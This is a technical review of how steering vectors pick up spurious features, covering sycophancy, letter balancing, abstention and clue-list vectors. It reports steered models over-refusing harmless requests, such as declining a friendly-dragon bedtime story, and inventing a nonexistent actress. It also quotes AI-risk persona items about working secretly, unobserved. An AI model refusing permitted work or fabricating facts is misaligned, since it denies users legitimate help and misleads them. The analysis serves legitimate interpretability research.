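Random vectors produced about a quarter of the CAA vector's effect in Gemma and more than half in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that part of the steering effect in Qwen may be a general sensitivity to perturbation. But the share in Qwen was about a quarter when measured by how often the model chose the sycophantic answer, which random vectors reduced by 5.3 percentage points and the CAA vector by 20.9.

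The random vectors lowered the average score whether Kelkar and colleagues added or subtracted them, as expected if the vectors disturb the model in a general way. One likely reason is that unsteered Qwen strongly prefers the sycophantic answer, and noise tends to weaken any strong preference. A vector that only added noise would then appear to reduce sycophancy.

Disturbance may also help explain why subtracting the vector for a Contrarian role reduced sycophancy in Qwen, while adding it did so in Gemma. The role's meaning doesn't obviously explain why a less contrarian model would agree less. Qwen's score fell by 2.27, about one and a half standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors at that strength, so some of the drop could have come from the size of the push.

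A shared direction does not easily explain the role vectors' success, because each had a cosine similarity below 0.17 in absolute value with the CAA vector. The role vectors and the CAA vector could still be linked further on in the model, since adding different vectors can lead later layers to the same result.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control because they may disturb a model less than a vector made from real activations. They spread their length over thousands of directions, many of which may have little influence on the output. Raj therefore also used a vector computed after shuffling the labels of the examples, and a vector matched to CAA by how much it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. CAA changed the target behaviors substantially more than any of the controls did. The same comparison for off-target behaviors would show how much of each shift comes from general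 disturbance.

Raj also measured lost ability, a common off-target shift. For each vector, Raj chose the setting with the strongest target effect that kept estimated losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested it on new questions. To pass, a setting had to stay within the limit and retain its effect on the target behavior. Only 37.5% of settings passed with a limit of one percentage point, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Some failures may be due to statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and each benchmark had at most 1,500 new questions.

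### Do vectors from different datasets agree?

If two datasets have different spurious features, their steering vectors should have only the target part in common. If the vectors are equally long and their remaining parts are orthogonal, their cosine similarity equals the common part's fraction of the squared length, as with the function vectors. But the common part also includes any spurious feature present in both datasets, so the cosine similarity is only an upper bound on the target's fraction.

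In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) put a hint toward a wrong answer into each question and built steering vectors to make models mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors built from GPQA and MMLU questions had a cosine similarity of 0.78. Their similarities to a vector built from the pooled data were 0.91 and 0.72, but the pooled data includes both question sets, so these two figures are not independent evidence.

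The vector from a third set, BBH, had cosine similarities of 0.15 and 0.04 with the other two vectors, but it still raised the rate of mentions on MMLU. It came from layer 3, while the others came from layers 15 and 10. The low similarities may therefore reflect the difference in layers as much as a difference in the data.

Vectors can also point in similar directions even when steering with them has little effect. For one set of vectors, Nguyen and colleagues used template-written reasoning to build a separate vector for each of four kinds of hint. In Gemma-3 4B, these vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 at a common layer, but steering barely changed how often the model mentioned the hints. The templates' shared wording may account for part of the similarity.

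Vectors pointing in different directions also had similar effects. Nguyen and colleagues optimized some vectors to make the model likely to write a chosen text. In the GPQA comparison, these vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mean-difference vectors in all three models. Yet in Gemma-3 12B, all four construction methods raised mentions of the hint on MMLU by 24 to 28 percentage points.

When nearly perpendicular vectors have the same effect, general disturbance is a plausible explanation, but these experiments did not test it by steering with random vectors. The individual responses provide a partial check. With the mean-difference vector on MMLU, 29% of responses began to mention the hint and 3% stopped. A general disturbance should cause more changes in both directions, so this effect looks specific. On GPQA, 22% began and 16% stopped, which looks much more like general disturbance.

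Agreement between datasets is most informative when a researcher chooses them to differ in the suspected feature, as Kuli did with the speakers. Two multiple-choice datasets that both have longer target answers would agree partly because of length.

### What behavior cannot reveal about a vector

Even a thorough behavioral test leaves much of a vector's content undetermined. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath start from the approximation that a small push at one layer changes the logits by $\alpha J v$. The matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

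$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. A steering vector could contain a large artifact of this kind and pass every output test.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. With ten random vectors per trait, classifiers' ratings of the replies changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The researchers count changes below 0.2 as negligible.

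The proof is narrower than the title suggests. It treats $J$ as a single matrix, but $J$ changes with the prompt, so $v_0$ would have to be inert for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the number of inert directions from how activations vary across prompts, not from $J$ itself, and they acknowledge that the two measures may not agree.

The vectors Venkatesh and Kurapath added also changed Qwen's outputs considerably. Adding one to the formality vector moved the logits by a distance of 41, compared with 44 for the formality vector itself, but the trait classifiers' scores hardly changed. In a separate test, the difference in scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

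These results are poor evidence for exact equivalence, but they support the warning that a test limited to the target behavior can easily miss an off-target shift. Two vectors can receive the same formality score and still change the output in different ways.

Testing each additional behavior reveals only a little more about a steering vector. In the linear approximation, each behavioral score depends on the vector $v$ only through a single number, $g \cdot v$. The 67 behaviors that Ong and colleagues scored would therefore determine at most 67 numbers about a vector with several thousand dimensions. An artifact in the remaining dimensions could still affect a behavior that nobody scored.

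A low cosine similarity between two working vectors does not prove that one contains an artifact. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained for the same task, with only the random seed changed, had low cosine similarity to each other. The data were identical, so the differences must have come from the training process.

The mean-difference formula gives a single vector for each dataset, and that vector depends on the data in a known way. A researcher can therefore change one feature of the examples, recompute the vector and see whether the off-target shift changes too.

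## Does balancing the dataset remove the artifact?

Balancing the answer letters removes much of the letter effect that a fixed assignment creates, but it doesn't make steering work equally well for both letters. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors over every possible assignment of letters, and in all four models the averaged vector favored meaning over letters more than the original did. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in all their data, but many of their vectors still worked much better when the target answer had one letter rather than the other.

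The two results are compatible because balancing addresses only the letter direction that a vector can contain, and a model can still respond unevenly to a vector without one.

### Four ways to balance the letters

The loosest way to balance the dataset is to assign the target answer to A or B at random. The letter's effect then cancels on average, but any one dataset will still have some imbalance between the letters by chance, and this shrinks only slowly as the dataset grows.

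An exact 50/50 split removes the chance imbalance, but it cancels the letter completely only if the letter contributes equally in both halves of the data. Suppose the target answer is A in every question about slang and B in every question about shutdown. If the letter contributes 10 units toward A in the slang questions and 6 units toward B in the shutdown questions, the average still has 2 units toward A. Splitting the letters evenly within each topic fixes the problem for topic, but any property the researcher did not think of can cause it again.

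A third design shows every question in both orders, so the target answer is at A once and at B once. It no longer matters which questions landed in which half. Let $T_i$ be the target part of the difference for question $i$, $L_i$ the letter's contribution when the target is at A, and $L_i'$ its contribution in the opposite direction when the target is at B. The average over the two orders is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T_i + L_i) + (T_i - L_i')\right] = T_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(L_i - L_i').$$

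The last term is zero if the letter has the same effect in both orders. It may not be zero if, for instance, the model treats a long option differently when it comes first.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* analyzes the same problem for answer scores instead of activations. If the effect of a position does not depend on which answer occupies it, averaging the logits over balanced orders recovers the model's preference exactly. Otherwise, an average error remains in each answer's score. If no error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The paper does not estimate $\varepsilon$ for real models, so it is unclear how much error usually remains after balancing.

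The strictest design is to build a vector for every assignment of labels to letters and average the vectors. With two options there are two assignments, so this is the same as showing both orders. The number of assignments rises to six with three options and 24 with four.

Three of the six letter assignments are enough to cancel the average letter difference. In Gao and colleagues' contrast between "taboo" and "expected", rotating the labels makes the letter part C − A, then A − B, then B − C, and these sum to zero. Including the other three assignments, which contain the same differences in reverse, should also cancel some effects that depend on which two letters are compared.

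"Yes" and "No" are harder to balance than letters. A researcher can swap the letters of two options without changing what the options mean, but swapping "Yes" and "No" under the same statement reverses the answer. To make "No" the target answer, the researcher needs a different statement that someone with the target trait would reject. The two halves of the dataset then differ in content as well as in the answer word.

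All four designs balance only the letter and the position that comes with it. If the target answers are longer or more polite than the others, they stay that way however the letters are assigned.

### Balanced letters, unreliable steering

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyze how steering varies from question to question. They used 40 datasets, made up of three drawn at random from each category of Anthropic's model-written persona questions, plus the sycophancy, TruthfulQA and AI-risk sets that Rimsky and colleagues had used. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

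Some datasets offer two statements as options, and others offer "Yes" and "No". In a typical yes/no question, the model must indicate whether it would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". Tan and colleagues balanced the extraction examples across the two option letters and, for yes/no questions, across all four combinations of letter and word.

They then computed steerability for each test question separately. For example, if the target answer's logit rises in a straight line from 1 below the other answer's at a strength of −1.5 to 2 above it at +1.5, the slope is 3 divided by 3, or 1. Tan and colleagues call a question with a negative slope anti-steerable.

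Steerability varied widely within datasets. For willingness to accept a neutral new goal, the questions clustered around one fairly high value. For myopic reward, a preference for immediate rewards over larger later ones, they formed two clusters. In some datasets, one cluster was below zero, and in several, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

To find out why, Tan and colleagues grouped the test questions by the letter and word of the target answer. If the answer's presentation didn't affect how well a vector worked, every group would have the same average steerability. In many datasets the averages differed greatly. Steering toward "Yes" generally worked better than steering toward "No", but A and B showed no such general pattern. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the target answer was labeled B, while one for the model's awareness of being a language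 model worked better when it was labeled A.

Tan and colleagues call this *steerability bias*. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for a letter, which raises that letter's score by the same amount at every steering strength and leaves the slope unchanged. Correcting the scores for this preference therefore would not remove steerability bias.

They also estimated how much of the variance in steerability the letter explains, and then how much the word explains after the letter's share is removed. They show these shares in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text. The letter and word explain a large part of the variance in some datasets, but most of it remains unexplained in others.

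The weak results do not seem to come from a poor choice of layer. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search for the worst-performing datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. Changing the range of steering strengths did not change the overall pattern either.

Tan and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets by average steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. The correlation fell to 0.586 when they changed the prompts, for example by telling the model to adopt or reject the trait. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But that conclusion concerns the average effect, and the correlation does not show that both models favor the same letter on the same dataset. The variance of steerability within datasets had a lower correlation between the models, 0.465.

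### A letter in the vector, or an uneven response to it?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the unreliable vectors encode spurious features instead of the behavior. They say that balancing the data cannot fix the bias, because they had already balanced it. If the bias comes from how the model responds, the vector does not have to encode a letter.

Suppose first that the vector does contain a letter component, which raises A relative to B by $\rho$ per unit of strength on every question. If the behavior part has an effect of $s$, steerability is

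$$s_A = s + \rho, \qquad s_B = s - \rho,$$

where the subscript is the letter of the target answer. With $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, steerability is 1.5 when the target is at A and −0.5 when it is at B. A balanced test set would then form two clusters, and half of its questions would be anti-steerable.

Now suppose the vector has no letter component but amplifies the model's existing preference. Steerability is then $km$, where $m$ is the unsteered logit difference in favor of the target answer and $k$ is a positive constant. A model that leans toward A will have a higher $m$ when the target is at A. If $m$ is 1.5 with the target at A and −0.5 with it at B, and $k$ is 1, steerability is again 1.5 and −0.5.

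The two explanations can produce identical results, so steerability bias alone cannot show whether the vector contains a letter. A high anti-steerable share does not show that the letter matters either, because a vector with no useful effect will also move about half of the questions the wrong way. The letter matters only if the failures are concentrated among questions with one of the two letters.

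With balanced data, a letter component from the dataset is unlikely to be the main cause, but balancing doesn't rule it out. Tan and colleagues describe the letters as randomized in one place and equally split in another. If they only flipped a coin for each of 400 extraction questions, a typical split would be 210 to 190, which would leave 5% of the letter difference in the vector. Based on the earlier estimate from Braun's data, the full letter difference is no more than about four times as long as the target part, so this remainder would make up less than 4% of the vector's squared length.

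Even a leftover that small could matter, because the part of Gao and colleagues' vectors that moved the letters was only 15% of the squared length. The leftover would also favor A in some datasets and B in others, as Tan and colleagues observed. Reassigning the letters at random and recomputing the vectors would test this explanation. If it is right, the preferred letter should change in about half of the datasets.

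Chance is a weaker explanation for the advantage for "Yes", because a random imbalance would favor "No" just as often. The advantage may come from the statements, since those with "Yes" as the target differ in content from those with "No". A letter effect could also survive exact balancing if the direction for the behavior happens to raise the score of A or B in that model. The vector would then contain a letter component that did not come from the data.

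A steering experiment in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* provides direct evidence that models can respond unevenly to a vector built without option letters. The vector came from answers written out in full, with no list of options, and it helped whichever answer the model already preferred.

The two explanations are hard to separate in the same experiment because the model already preferred the correct answer to every question used to build the vector. Correctness and probability were therefore confounded in the data, just as the behavior and the letter are confounded when every target is at A. Vectors built from questions on which the model preferred the wrong answer pointed the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection. Some of the apparent unevenness in the response may thus come from another unbalanced feature, the answer's initial probability. Balancing the letters does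 not balance that feature, but an equal mix of both kinds of question might.

Amplification does not fully account for Tan and colleagues' results either. If each model had one preferred letter, steering should favor that letter in every dataset, but the favored letter varied between datasets. Amplification could still explain this if the model's own letter preference varies in the same way. A simple test would be to compare that preference with the steerability bias in each dataset.

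Another of their findings fits the idea that the starting preference matters. They built vectors with one prompt and used them with another, for instance after adding "You believe you are being watched by humans". The vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship is fairly weak, with a rank correlation between the difference in behavior and transfer success of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen.

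Braun proposes a third explanation, that the model does not represent the behavior as a single direction. A fixed vector would then fit some questions and not others, whether or not the vector encodes an answer letter. Some of the prompt formats Braun and colleagues compared did not end in an answer letter, and vectors from these formats also moved a substantial share of questions the wrong way.

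The final answer letter is therefore probably not the main reason questions are anti-steerable in general, although a model about to answer may already encode a letter. A curved representation would explain why a vector fails on some questions, but not why the target's letter predicts which questions those are.

The data from Tan and colleagues fit an uneven response better than a letter component that came from the dataset. A more direct test would be to steer the model on questions where neither option shows the behavior. The vector should still shift the scores between A and B if it has a letter component, but not if it only amplifies the behavior.

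### A vector averaged over all six assignments

Gao and colleagues used one fixed assignment of letters for their original vectors, so the letter direction was certainly present in the data. Their experiment is therefore a better test of whether balancing removes it. They extracted a vector from the same training pairs under each of the six assignments of "taboo", "normal" and "expected" to A, B and C, averaged the six vectors, and rescaled the average to the original vector's length. They then tested it under the same 108 combinations of labels, identifiers and row orders as the original.

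The table gives the identifier effect minus the meaning effect. A positive number means the vector follows the old identifier more than the meaning.

| Model | Fixed letters | Balanced letters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.66 | −2.96 | 2.31 |
| Llama | 0.48 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Gemma | 0.82 | −0.86 | 1.68 |
| Average | 0.58 | −0.96 | 1.54 |

Llama and Gemma switched from following the identifier to following the meaning. Mistral still followed the identifier slightly more than the meaning. Qwen, which already favored the meaning, favored it much more strongly.

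The difference can shrink because the identifier effect falls, because the meaning effect rises, or both. Gao and colleagues do not report the two effects separately for the balanced vector, but two other results help distinguish these explanations. When the test questions used the original letters, the gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26. When the answers were the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The two gains are on different scales, so only the changes within each test are meaningful.

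Much of the increase with word answers probably comes from the rescaling. Averaging the six vectors cancels whatever changes with the assignment, so the average was about 75% as long as the individual vectors. Gao and colleagues lengthened it by a factor of 1.24 to 1.48, depending on the model and contrast.

If the part common to all six vectors produced the whole gain with word answers, lengthening that part by the typical factor of 1.34 would raise the gain from 2.85 to about 3.8, close to the observed 3.91. Balancing therefore seems to have added little or no meaning to the vector. It removed the letter part, and rescaling then lengthened what remained.

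The same assumption gives a rough estimate of the remaining identifier effect. Over the 108 combinations, the original vectors had an average meaning effect of 0.79 and an average identifier effect of 1.37. Multiplying the meaning effect by 1.34 gives about 1.06. The observed difference is −0.96, so the identifier effect would have to be about 0.1. By this estimate, the identifier effect is close to zero in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and about 0.6 in Mistral, where it was originally 2.0.

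These figures assume that steering effects grow in proportion to the vector's length, which is only approximately true at this strength. Still, the drop with the original letters supports the same conclusion. In that test, the letter and the meaning favor the same answer, so a vector that lost its letter component should lose most of its gain.

The test with word answers, where the old letters could not help, shows that the useful part of the vector survived balancing. Testing only with the original letters would have suggested that balancing ruined the vector, because almost three quarters of the gain disappeared on that test.

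The lengths also suggest how much of the original vectors depended on the assignment. If the six vectors are equally long and their average is 75% as long, the part common to all six has about 56% of the squared length, and the other 44% changes with the assignment. This is much more than the 15% in the directions that directly moved the letters, so a large part of what varied with the letters may have had little effect on the choice of letter.

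The balanced vector may still contain the label word. "Expected" is on the same side of the contrast under every assignment, so averaging cannot separate the word from the judgment that a behavior is expected. Gao and colleagues built another vector from short prompts that contained only a label, without a scenario or answer options. When the answers were words, this vector had a gain of 2.62, close to the original vector's 2.85, so a vector for the words alone can produce most of that gain without any information about social norms. The label-only vector had far less effect when the answers were letters or nonsense words.

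Balancing also did not help the models tell the scenarios apart. In each pair, the label "expected" should fit one scenario better than the other, and Gao and colleagues measured how often the model ranked them correctly. Compared with random vectors, the balanced vector lowered this accuracy by 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points, depending on the form of the answers. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because a fixed vector pushes the model the same way in both scenarios. The balanced vector follows the meaning of a label without improving the model's understanding of when the label applies.

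### Tests on newer models

Gao and colleagues' experiment used four models newer than the two that Tan and colleagues mainly used, but they investigated a different question. They compared how far a vector follows the letter with how far it follows the meaning, and did not report whether steerability becomes equal across letters.

Tan and colleagues extended one of their results to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Average steerability by dataset was highly correlated between every pair of the four models. This suggests that the difference between easy and hard datasets is not limited to older or smaller models, but the comparison does not separate the results by letter.

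Raj tests seven behaviors on models that include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and scores the answer with the target meaning, whatever its letter. This is a sensible way to measure the average effect, because if the test letters are balanced, a letter component adds $\rho$ to the logit difference on half of the questions and subtracts it on the other half, so it cancels in the average. The average can therefore look good even when the vector fails on most questions where the target answer has one of the letters.

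*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) presents each test scenario in both orders. According to the paper, this exposes answers that depend on the order but does not by itself eliminate the model's bias toward certain options. The paper builds its steering directions from gradients instead of mean differences, so it does not test whether balancing the extraction data improves a CAA vector.

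Even when a test uses both answer orders, the result depends on how the researcher averages the scores. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* shows that averaging logits cancels a constant position effect, but averaging probabilities does not. Suppose a model's logits favor the target answer by 1 and the first position by 3. The target's probability is 98% when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, which averages to 55%. Averaging the logits before converting to a probability gives 73%, which matches the 1-logit preference. Averaging probabilities can therefore make a real preference look weak when the position effect is strong, and can make a change in that effect under steering look like a change in the behavior.

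Tan and colleagues compared steerability by letter, but no one appears to have repeated the comparison on recent models using vectors from both fixed and balanced data. Building both vectors from the same questions and measuring steerability separately for each letter would show how much balancing reduces the bias.

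## Do pairs that differ in only one feature give a cleaner vector?

Matched pairs can make a steering vector stronger, but no published experiment clearly shows that they make it cleaner. In the most direct comparison, vectors from pairs that differed in one phrase had a larger effect on how often a model declined to answer than vectors from unmatched examples. The researchers did not compare the two kinds of vectors' effects on other behaviors, but the matched vectors did change some.

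Two prompts can differ in very little text and still differ in more than one feature. The prompts in a CAA pair differ by a single token, the answer letter, and the vector can still encode that letter. A counterfactual pair also has to hold constant everything else the changed words convey, which is difficult when the feature of interest is semantic.

### Filling a slot with its opposite

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made matched pairs for three situations in which a model should abstain, meaning that it should decline to answer. The question may be ambiguous, its subject may be unknown to the model, or the request may be harmful. They call their pairs slot-flipped and build them with the help of a language model, Kimi-K3:

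1. Take a question or request from an existing dataset and find the phrase that makes it answerable or not.
2. Replace that phrase with an empty slot, which leaves a template.
3. Fill the slot with a phrase of the same type and the opposite effect, such as an invented title in place of a real one. These phrases come from a second set of questions or requests.
4. Check the pair with fixed rules, for example on length and leftover placeholders. Then ask Kimi-K3 whether each side is what it should be and whether the two differ only in the intended phrase. Discard the pair if any check fails.

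| Reason to abstain | The model should abstain | The model should answer | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | 1,199 of 1,200 |
| Unknown subject | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? | 767 of 1,000 |
| Harmful request | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. | 377 of 500 |

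Kimi-K3 both writes and judges the pairs, so when judging, it may miss the same differences it missed when writing. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that the rules catch only some of these differences.

### A larger effect on abstention

For each reason to abstain, Itai and colleagues computed a vector from 64 pairs. They subtracted the average last-token activation on the "answer" side from the average on the "abstain" side and rescaled the result to length one. They also computed comparison vectors from 64 examples per side that shared no templates. For harmful requests, these examples came from AdvBench and Alpaca, as they did for the original refusal direction.

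They steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at one layer at a time and tested each vector on 128 other pairs per reason. A second model judged whether each reply was an abstention. From these judgments, they calculated how often Qwen3-4B abstained when it should have and how often it abstained when it should have answered.

At a strength of 16, adding the matched vectors at some middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented subjects. In one example, the unsteered model confidently gave a date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance, while the steered model asked which bill the user meant. Abstention on harmful requests could not increase, because the unsteered model already refused all of them. Subtracting the vectors reduced justified abstention on all three types of prompt.

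The unmatched vectors had consistently smaller effects for all three reasons, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Random vectors had no clear effect, although Itai and colleagues ran that control only once.

### Why the matched vectors may have worked better

If matching removed artifacts, the matched vectors should have larger effects. Every vector had length one, so a component that encodes the source of the data leaves a smaller component for abstention. At a strength of 16, an unmatched vector whose cosine with the abstention direction is 0.5 would move the activation only 8 units along that direction. Raising the strength is not a good remedy, because at 32 more than a tenth of the replies in some settings collapsed into repetition or similar failures.

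Random noise could also explain the difference. Suppose the subject and wording of a query typically move its activation by 5 units, and the need to abstain moves it by 1. In a well-matched pair, most of the 5 units cancel. With 64 unrelated queries on each side, the noise left in the vector has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{25}{64} + \tfrac{25}{64}} \approx 0.88,$$

which is almost as long as the abstention part. Unlike an artifact, this noise shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,199 queries on each side, it would fall to about 0.2.

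Noise is an especially plausible explanation for the gap on ambiguous questions. Both unmatched groups came from the same dataset, AmbigQA, so matching probably removed little difference in source, yet the matched vector was stronger. Itai and colleagues had hundreds of examples for every reason but used 64. Recomputing the unmatched vectors from all of them would show how much of the gap comes from noise.

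The test may have favored the matched vectors, because its questions came from the same slot method as the matched pairs. In the test on harmful requests, for example, both sides were phrased like AdvBench. If an unmatched vector partly encodes the difference in phrasing between AdvBench and Alpaca, that part doesn't help on this test. Itai and colleagues note that they did not test their vectors on questions from other sources. A fairer comparison would use questions that neither method produced.

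A larger effect on abstention does not imply smaller effects on other behaviors. Adding the matched vectors also made the model decline more questions it should have answered, and this increase was larger than with the unmatched vectors. To test which vector is cleaner, a researcher could set the strengths so that both vectors raise justified abstention equally, then compare needless abstention, fluency and accuracy. Itai and colleagues compared the vectors at equal strengths and examined reply quality only through examples.

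### What the swap still changes

Replacing lock-picking with meal planning changes the topic as well as the harmfulness. Across the dataset, the harmful requests are about crime and attacks and the harmless ones are about everyday tasks, so the difference in topic does not average out. In a closer pair, one request would be about picking the lock on a neighbor's door and the other about picking the lock on one's own. The requests would still differ in whose door it is, but that is what makes one of them harmful.

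The invented subjects raise a similar problem. "Starlight Reverie" is unknown to the model, but it may also sound made up. Real but obscure novels would help separate being unknown from sounding made up, because the model would not know them either, but their titles would sound like those of other books.

The ambiguous questions are the closest to minimal pairs, but the clear and ambiguous versions still differ consistently in other ways. When the edit removes a qualifier such as "2006", the ambiguous version is always shorter and often has one fewer date or number. In the *Casino Royale* example, the clear question also contains its own answer. The slot method can therefore introduce spurious features that two random groups of questions would not have.

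The two sides of each pair also differ because Kimi-K3 edited only one of them. For ambiguous questions and unknown subjects, the original is the answerable version and the edited one calls for abstention. For harmful requests, the original is the harmful version. If edited sentences are slightly less natural, the vectors will also capture that difference. Editing half of the pairs in each direction would balance this effect.

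Itai and colleagues also measured the distance between the two sides' activations relative to the spread within each side. This ratio peaked at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for unknown subjects, but did not rise noticeably in the middle layers for ambiguous questions. They attribute this to how little the ambiguous questions differ from their counterparts. Separation was largest where the swap changed the whole topic, which is another reason not to treat good separation as a sign of a clean vector.

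### Effects on the other reasons to abstain

The matched vectors also affected abstention on question types they weren't built for. The unknown-subject and harmful-request vectors each changed behavior on both other question types. The ambiguity vector affected questions about unknown subjects but not harmful requests.

In one test, Itai and colleagues subtracted the vector for harmful requests and asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model said it did not recall such a character, but the steered model named an actress who does not exist. So an attempt to reduce unnecessary refusals could make a model invent facts.

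The vectors overlap only slightly. At their most effective layers, the cosine similarity was 0.190 between unknown subjects and harmful requests, 0.163 between ambiguity and unknown subjects, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harmful requests. These figures are approximate because the layers differ slightly. Random directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

Even a small overlap can matter at high strength. With a cosine of 0.190, adding 16 units of one vector also adds about 3 units along the other, and the matched vectors had noticeable effects at low strengths. Overlap could explain much of the cross-effects, although a vector could also affect the behaviors that other vectors target through later layers.

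The vector for harmful requests affected the model's responses to ambiguous questions, but the ambiguity vector did not affect its responses to harmful requests. Overlap between the vectors cannot explain this difference on its own, because cosine similarity is symmetric. A likely reason is that the unsteered model refused every harmful request in the test. If it did so by a wide margin, modest steering would not change its answer.

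The remaining overlap may come from a general signal for declining, which would be part of the target behavior in all three vectors rather than an artifact. In all three datasets, the model is more likely to decline on one side than on the other, and the last activation before its reply probably reflects that. Traces of Kimi-K3's editing are a less likely cause, because they would have opposite signs in the vectors for unknown subjects and harmful requests, yet those two vectors overlap the most.

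Itai and colleagues cite Son and colleagues, who also used shared templates and found that refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety share a large component. Neither result shows whether matching reduced the overlap. Testing this would require the same measurements for the unmatched vectors, and Itai and colleagues report cosines only for the matched ones.

### Matching with shared clues

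*AutoLexSteer* applies matching to single words, for which a question-and-answer format is awkward. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it prompts the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The list for "bank" is money, finance, teller and account, and the list for "treasury" is money, finance, bonds and reserve. The first two clues fit both words and keep the subject constant, while the last two distinguish them. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the end of the two lists.

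GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then reduce them to about 130, or roughly a quarter:

- The word filter removes lists that contain either answer, a close synonym or an empty word such as "thing". It also removes pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
- The GPT-4o filter asks six yes-or-no questions, including whether the shared clues fit both words and whether the lists are balanced in style and difficulty.
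- The separability filter trains a classifier on the model's activations and requires it to rank a positive list above a negative one at least 70% of the time.
- The duplicate filter merges pairs whose positive lists are nearly the same.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 15 nouns and had it complete unfinished sentences. GPT-4o scored each completion from 0 (no shift toward the target word's meaning) to 2 (a clear shift). The average score was 1.28 on sentences that already suggested the target word, 0.66 on sentences that suggested the related word, and 0.18 on unrelated sentences.

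For comparison, they made a vector by subtracting the model's input embeddings, which represent words before any layer processes them. This vector scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 on the same three kinds of sentence. It also made continuations of unrelated sentences less natural, raising their perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) by 1.42, compared with 0.08 for the clue-list vector.

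That comparison cannot show that matching helped. The embedding vector contains no context and comes from before the first layer, but the researchers added it at a middle layer, where the model represents words differently. The embedding vector would probably have done badly whether or not the clue lists were well matched.

In a more informative test, the researchers removed one filter at a time. The last column shows the score on unrelated sentences divided by the score on sentences that suggest the target, so a lower number means a more selective vector.

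| Filter removed | Target sentences | Unrelated sentences | Unrelated divided by target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Word filter | 1.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o filter | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Separability filter | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Duplicate filter | 1.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Together, the filters seem to make the vectors stronger and more selective, but only the separability filter has more than a small effect. That filter selects for a clear difference in the activations, whatever its source, so its large effect is not evidence that removing spurious features helps. It is also unclear how the filter discards individual pairs, because the classifier's accuracy applies to a whole group of lists.

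The effect of the length rule is unknown because the test removes it together with the other rules in the word filter. The rule probably matters little here, because the word filter discards only about 18% of the lists, mostly for revealing the answer or using empty words, and GPT-4o already has instructions to write lists of similar length. The effect of the shared clues is also unknown because no version omits them.

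*AutoLexSteer* also compares its vectors with CAA's on refusal and honesty, using prompts that call for the behavior and prompts that do not. A high score on the second kind means the model refused harmless requests or disputed reasonable opinions.

| | Refusal, when called for | Refusal, when not | Honesty, when called for | Honesty, when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
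| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

For each point the CAA vector added where the behavior was appropriate, it added more than half a point where it was inappropriate, compared with about a sixth of a point for the clue-list vector. When asked for a bedtime story about a friendly dragon, the model wrote it with the clue-list vector but declined with the CAA vector, saying that fire-breathing creatures might not suit all young readers.

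This is the best available evidence that a different kind of contrast can reduce unwanted effects, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. The clue-list vectors used different data and a different format, and each was an average of vectors for three contrasting words, so any of these differences could have helped. The clue lists for honesty also include "no", "wrong" and "mistaken", so the vector may still encode disagreement, which would fit the increase on reasonable opinions from 0.12 to 0.30.

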